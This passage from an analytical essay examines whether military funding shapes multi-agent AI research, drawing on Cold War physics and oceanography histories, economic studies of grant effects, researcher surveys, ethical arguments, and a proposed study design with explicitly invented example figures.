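The figures count applications, so they don't show whether researchers changed subject. A roboticist who avoided the fund may have done the same research with a civilian grant, and too few of the funded projects deal with multi-agent AI to show a preference for any kind of game. The figures do show that academics can refuse a military funder in large numbers if they have other sources of money.

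### How far the countries can be compared

| | Who writes the problem | What may be published | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: ALADDIN | A company, a civilian council and the academics | Over 80 papers, alongside eight patents | Mixed-motive and team |
| Britain: cyber defense | Dstl and its allies, partly through the simulator | Most unclassified results, after notice | Team, against a scripted opponent |
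| China: game confrontation | The state sets broad themes, but military requests are mostly hidden | Whatever passes a secrecy review | Mostly zero-sum |
| EU: defense projects | The Commission and member states | Largely the participants' choice | Team |
| Japan: defense ministry fund | The ministry's procurement agency | All results, in principle | Too few cases |

The framing column is the least certain. Each entry is based on a handful of programs, chosen partly because their documents are public, and secret work may well involve more opponents. The mixed-motive entry comes from the program that a civilian funder partly paid for. That funding may explain the framing, but ONR asked for the same kind of research in its 2024 topic without a civilian partner.

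Funding amounts are even harder to compare because they cover different things. The £5.5 million for ALADDIN covers university research, the £2.5 million for the British swarm paid for aircraft and flight trials, and the European total includes weapons development. China publishes no figure for military spending on multi-agent research, and an estimate based on its open papers would mostly reflect how much the country allows researchers to publish.

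## Whether the money changes the research or follows it

Comparing countries shows what military funders asked for, but not what researchers would have studied without them. Historians have debated that question since the 1980s, mostly in relation to American physics and oceanography. Economists have measured some effects of funding in medical research, small companies and whole industries. None of these studies covers multi-agent AI, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

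### Forman and Kevles on Cold War physics

Paul Forman opened the debate with a 1987 journal article, and Kaiser (2020) reviews its main figures in an MIT lecture. US funding for basic research in physics grew by a factor of 25 in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. Defense-related agencies provided 96 percent of the money in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, even though the National Science Foundation had opened in between. Forman counts the Atomic Energy Commission as defense-related because it ran the nuclear weapons complex, although it was nominally civilian. By the same standard, defense money supported John Nash's 1950 note on equilibrium, in which Nash thanked the commission, yet the note has no obvious connection with weapons.

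Forman concluded that military money had changed physics. Jouvenet (2022) explains in *L'océan sous surveillance* that Forman thought physicists had come to pursue technical feats and gadgets instead of an understanding of nature's laws. Daniel Kevles replied that physicists had kept control of their intellectual program. In *Cold war and hot physics*, he points out that particle physics flourished under military patronage, as did microelectronics, which had much more direct military uses.

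The disagreement is more about what physicists would have done with other money than about who paid, and that can't be tested directly. Individual fields give some clues. Benjamin Wilson argues, according to an article in Physics Today, that nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light changes the materials it passes through, grew out of plans in the early 1960s to shoot down missiles with lasers. If Wilson is right, a military problem created a field of basic physics. But the same article reports that in the 1950s, half of the Office of Naval Research's R&D money went to nonmilitary research, mostly at universities.

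Kaiser's own figures suggest a third possibility, that the money changed physics by paying to train more physicists. After the war, the number of physics doctorates grew about twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined. Population growth can't explain this, because the share of Americans aged 25 to 29 was falling at the time. Such growth is fragile, and when doctorates later declined across the universities, physics fell the most sharply.

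### What oceanographers did not study

Evidence of research that never happened is harder to find. Naomi Oreskes looked for it in the archives of American oceanography, which depended heavily on the Navy during the Cold War. Her book *Science on a Mission* (2021) describes a 1965 proposal by the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich to look for giant squid with Alvin, a submersible the Navy had paid for. The Navy refused, and sea life was not one of its priorities, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. Jouvenet adds that a Japanese team's first observation of a giant squid in its natural surroundings made news in 2005. Oreskes also argues that oceanographers could have made climate change a central subject at any time from the 1950s to the 1970s, but that the military agenda prevented it.

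The Navy's interests also led to discoveries. *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of the book, describes how problems with sonar drew attention to the thermocline, an ocean layer where temperature changes quickly with depth. Almost everyone else had ignored it, and the work contributed to an influential model of how deep water circulates. Alvin, which the Navy wanted for rescue and salvage, later took scientists to the hot springs on the ocean floor. Steering research can therefore advance some parts of a science while leaving gaps in others.

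Oreskes's critics reply that every funder turns down proposals, so a refused squid expedition proves little. Some oceanographers remember the Office of Naval Research (ONR) as a very generous patron. One who worked at Woods Hole, a leading research center in Massachusetts, in the early 1970s later found an ONR document about the "military relevance" of his group's project. ONR's staff had made up the relevance so they could fund what the scientists wanted to do. The Mansfield Amendment encouraged this kind of paperwork. On the other side, Woods Hole's director, Paul Fye, told NSF in 1959 that links with military projects had influenced the direction of research to some degree. But Fye was asking NSF for money at the time, which gave him a reason to complain about the Navy.

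More generally, Watkins and Ohnesorge conclude from the book that scientists' own accounts of a funder's influence are unreliable. Oreskes argues that oceanographers "painted their projects white", meaning that they later pretended military interests had not motivated or shaped their work. She rejects the common story that they only pretended their projects had military value so that the Navy would pay for them. A theorist who says today that an ONR grant changed nothing may be right, but the statement is weak evidence, and so is a critic's belief that the grant must have changed something.

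A military funder can probably prevent less research in multi-agent AI than in oceanography. Aldrich could not look for squid without a submersible, and very few existed. Studying the game of the two robots with different owners requires a salary, perhaps a student, and a computer, which NSF or a university can provide. Large experiments with AI agents are more like Aldrich's search, because they require computing power that few academics can afford.

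A funder that chooses the research question may still not get the answer it wants. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, cite a military-funded project that interviewed refugees from the Soviet Union. The researchers concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Funders have even less control over the answers in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who paid for it. In multi-agent theory, the influence to look for is therefore on which theorems people try to prove.

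### The price of a change of topic

Economists can avoid relying on scientists' memories by observing what scientists do when money becomes available. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also requests applications on particular topics, much as the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) does. Myers measured how similar each request was to a scientist's earlier work, then compared how much this similarity and the amount of money offered affected whether the scientist applied.

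The resemblance between a grant's topic and a scientist's existing work mattered much more. The American Economic Association, which published the study, wrote in its summary that researchers "generally like to stay in their lane". Myers estimates that it takes a substantial amount of money to move a scientist even to a slightly different topic. But targeted grants also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Both findings favor selection, in which the funder mostly gets people who were already close to the topic.

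MURI's low success rate further weakens the incentive to switch subjects. In fiscal 2026, 4.4 percent of white papers led to an award, and the average award was $7.5 million. A white paper was therefore worth an average of about $333,000 to its team over five years, or $42,000 per professor on a team of eight. Few professors would drop a promising subject for that amount, but many would rewrite a few pages to fit the topic. At the full proposal stage, the average value rose to about $2 million, or $250,000 per professor. Pressure to fit the topic should be greatest at that stage, after the team has already chosen its approach.

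Myers's result may not apply to the choice of game, however. A biologist who changes topic may need new animals, equipment and staff. A theorist who has spent years on equilibria in mixed-motive games can use many of the same techniques on zero-sum games, and changing the payoffs in a simulation may take an afternoon. Because most of the work stays the same, a modest grant could be enough to prompt the switch. Doctoral students have even less to lose because they have not yet built expertise in any subject. If defense money steers multi-agent research, its influence is most likely to appear in small changes of framing and in students' first projects.

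### Open and specified Air Force competitions

How much a funder specifies in advance may matter as much as how much it pays. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies an Air Force program that funds research at small companies. The program's usual competitions have very narrow topics, such as finding a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials" (quoted in Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*). In 2018, the Air Force added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

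Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design because better companies win more often, which would make a simple comparison of winners and losers misleading. Three evaluators score each proposal, and the Air Force funds those that rank above a cutoff. If it funds four out of ten, the fourth- and fifth-ranked companies should be much alike except that only the fourth gets the money. Any large difference in what they do later is probably an effect of the award.

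The main sample had 2,283 companies that applied from 2017 to 2019 and had never won before. The table shows the effects of winning an open award. The averages are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages Howell and colleagues report.

| Later outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the program | 17% | +11.4 points |
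| Venture capital investment | 7% | +12 points |
| Patent | 11% | +8.9 points |
| Highly original patent | 4% | +7 points |

Winning a specified competition had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It did make a company more likely to win another award from the same program, which Howell and colleagues call lock-in. Open competitions attracted younger companies, more of them from places like Silicon Valley, but this does not explain the whole difference in results. Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to specified competitions. Winning a specified competition did increase patenting when the topic was worded more broadly.

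Open awards seem to have worked partly because companies could adapt something they were already developing for civilian customers. The Air Force followed the companies' ideas, but its money still made a large difference to what they achieved, so a funder that only selects existing work can have a large effect by expanding it. Lock-in is closer to what critics of military funding fear, since companies that won awards to answer the Air Force's questions became regular suppliers without becoming more inventive.

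By analogy, ONR's 2024 topic on multi-agent systems, with its four broad questions, should leave more room for new ideas than DICE, the DARPA program that fixes the number of agents and limits their messages. The analogy is loose because Howell and colleagues studied applied research at companies and counted patents and investments, whereas a theorist produces papers and students. They also measured how much the companies achieved, not whether the companies changed subject. Two of the four authors had ties to the sponsor. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell was an unpaid government employee for the study.

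### Whether defense research displaces other research

Defense money could also affect a field by changing how much companies spend on research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found that when government-funded R&D in an industry or company rose by 10 percent, privately funded R&D rose by 5 to 6 percent. At that rate, if an industry gets $100 million from the government and spends $400 million of its own, another $10 million from the government would bring $20 million to $24 million in extra private spending. If the government had instead been paying for research that companies would have funded anyway, they might have spent less, and the total would hardly have changed.

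Governments may favor industries that are about to grow, which would make the money look more effective than it is. To address this, Moretti and colleagues used predicted changes in defense R&D as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes government spending for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. A war, for instance, can raise military research budgets whether or not the aircraft industry has promising ideas. They applied the method to industries in many rich countries and to companies in France. They also found that government R&D in one country increased private R&D in the same industry abroad.

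This is good evidence that defense spending enlarges the research around it, but little evidence of what kind of research results. Universities also differ from industries in that their most limited resource is people's time. A student who spends four years on drone teams can't spend the same years on bargaining, so defense money could increase total spending while displacing particular subjects. If the industry result holds for AI, some of the growth would appear in company-funded papers, and a count of defense acknowledgments would miss it.

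### DARPA's benchmarks and language research

The closest evidence from AI concerns research on language. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers about how their field had changed. Widder and colleagues, a team that includes Gururaja, cite the interviews as evidence that the Department of Defense (DoD) changed the field's course and culture when it moved from "patient" funding to benchmarks.

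A patient funder supports a group for years and judges its work by reading it. A funder that uses a benchmark gives every team the same data and the same test, then ranks them by score. In speech recognition, the usual score is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the speaker said. A theory of why people hesitate in the middle of a sentence doesn't improve a team's score unless it reduces those errors. Methods that improve the score quickly will attract money and students, even though the funder has not told anyone which method to use. DICE's playoffs and leaderboard could put the same pressure on theories of coordination, while MATHBAC's demand for mathematical explanations offers some protection.

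The interviews have the weakness that Watkins and Ohnesorge describe, since researchers were recalling events that were sometimes decades old. There is also no comparable field of language research that developed without DARPA. Cheaper computers and larger collections of text would have favored measurable, data-driven methods anyway, and technology companies later adopted benchmarks eagerly. DARPA may have hastened a change that would have come without it. Still, the interviews point to a form of steering that a list of research topics would miss, because language researchers could keep their subject but change how they studied it.

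### What AI researchers think of military money

Researchers' willingness to accept military money depends on what the money is for. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences. Most opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons, but they objected much less to other military uses, especially logistics. In a 2020 survey of 160 AI professionals at US companies, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most felt positive or neutral about working on defense-funded projects. They were more willing to work on projects with humanitarian uses.

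These surveys measure opinions, and people sometimes accept money from sources they object to. But the surveys suggest that objections would affect some programs more than others. DARPA's air combat program is plainly about weapons, so it may lose applicants who would accept a MURI grant to prove theorems about equilibria. The more military programs would then be left with the people most comfortable with military aims, and their work might look as if the money had changed it even if it hadn't.

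### Whether basic research implicates its authors

Some critics think even the theorems are a moral problem. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue that AI researchers are "implicated subjects", Michael Rothberg's term for people who contribute to or benefit from a harmful system that they neither started nor control. AI researchers contribute methods that end up in weapons, and they benefit through grants, salaries and status. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia say they don't aim to assign guilt. They want researchers to refuse military money if they can, and otherwise to examine how their work serves military agendas and how they might collectively sabotage those agendas. They recognize that a tenured professor can take risks that a foreign student can't.

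Widder and colleagues add that the phrase "basic research" gives researchers moral cover by letting them think of their work as unconnected with war, although the calls for proposals mention military uses. They cite a debate at Carnegie Mellon University about which projects count as weapons research. The university's definition of "non-weapons" work covered Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, because the university itself had not mounted weapons on it.

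Universities that accept military money often describe it as public service. The Nation quotes Maria Zuber, then MIT's vice-president for research, who said that a $15 million partnership with the Air Force fit "MIT's core value of service to the nation" and referred to the researchers who "choose to participate". The Nation objects that the partnership places Air Force personnel on the main campus and that universities have hardly discussed whether this is appropriate. Individual consent does not fully answer that objection, because a student whose adviser's only grant comes from the Air Force may have little real choice.

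This argument depends heavily on whether the money changes the research. Suppose a professor would have proved the same theorem with an NSF grant. If harm depends on consequences, taking the Navy's money instead adds nothing to the Navy's weapons, and the NSF grant can go to someone else. On Rothberg's view, the professor may be implicated anyway, because the theorem is still useful to the Navy. But then refusing the grant would not help much either, since the Navy can read the published proof. The case for refusal is strongest if military money steers research or greatly enlarges it, or if, as Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia believe, accepting it makes military ties seem normal.

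Defenders of the funding have a similar difficulty. If they say the grants leave research exactly as it would have been, they undermine the claim that the grants serve the nation. Their best answer is that defense money lets more people do work they had already chosen. That is a reasonable defense of a MURI grant, but it implies that the military affects the size of each part of the field.

### A study that could measure steering

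Researchers could measure steering in multi-agent AI by adapting the Air Force study to MURI. They would compare winning teams with teams the DoD narrowly rejected on the same topic, using each team's papers from the five years before and the five years after the decision. A third group would be researchers who did not apply but whose earlier work was equally close to the topic, by a measure like Myers's.

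Suppose 30 percent of each group's multi-agent papers are about zero-sum games at first, and the DoD then publishes a topic on adversaries. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Narrowly rejected teams | 30% | 38% | 8 points |
| Similar researchers who did not apply | 30% | 33% | 3 points |

The field as a whole has drifted by 3 points. The rejected teams moved 5 points more than the field, which may be an effect of preparing a proposal. The winners moved 7 points more than the rejected teams, which is the best estimate of the award's effect. A study that compared only winners and rejected teams would miss the 5-point shift, because both groups had already adapted to the call. That shift is also the least certain part, since teams may apply because they were already turning to the subject.

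The study would need to count the papers on each topic as well as measure the topic's share of a team's output. If a winning team went from 10 papers a year to 20 and the share on zero-sum games stayed at 30 percent, the award would have added three such papers a year without shifting the team toward that topic. To detect relabeling, readers who did not know the funder could classify each paper from its model and theorems, with the introduction removed.

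The main obstacle is the small number of awards. Let σ be the typical variation between teams in how much their share changes, and δ the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

teams. If σ is 20 points and δ is 10, *n* is 63. Only one of 97 recent MURI topics was centrally about multi-agent AI, and it produced two awards. Even if researchers included related topics in control, networks and machine learning, and found three suitable pairs of teams a year, they would need 21 years of records. Adding the service offices' grants to single professors would make the study much more practical. It would also bring in less famous researchers, who may have more reason to adapt to a call.

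The study would need the DoD's cooperation, because the DoD does not publish the names or scores of rejected teams. The Air Force has already given Howell and colleagues this kind of information about companies. Matching papers to grants is feasible, since the House committee on China did it for about 1,400 papers. Rejected teams may later get other defense money, which would make the effect of an award look smaller than it is, so the study should record all their funding.

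A simpler addition would be to ask applicants, before they know the result, what they will work on if they are not funded. Their answers would be more reliable than later recollections, and researchers could check them against what the rejected teams did. DARPA may still have time to ask DICE and MATHBAC applicants. Applicants might worry that an honest answer, such as "the same thing", would count against them, so an outside university could collect the answers and keep them sealed until DARPA had made its decisions.
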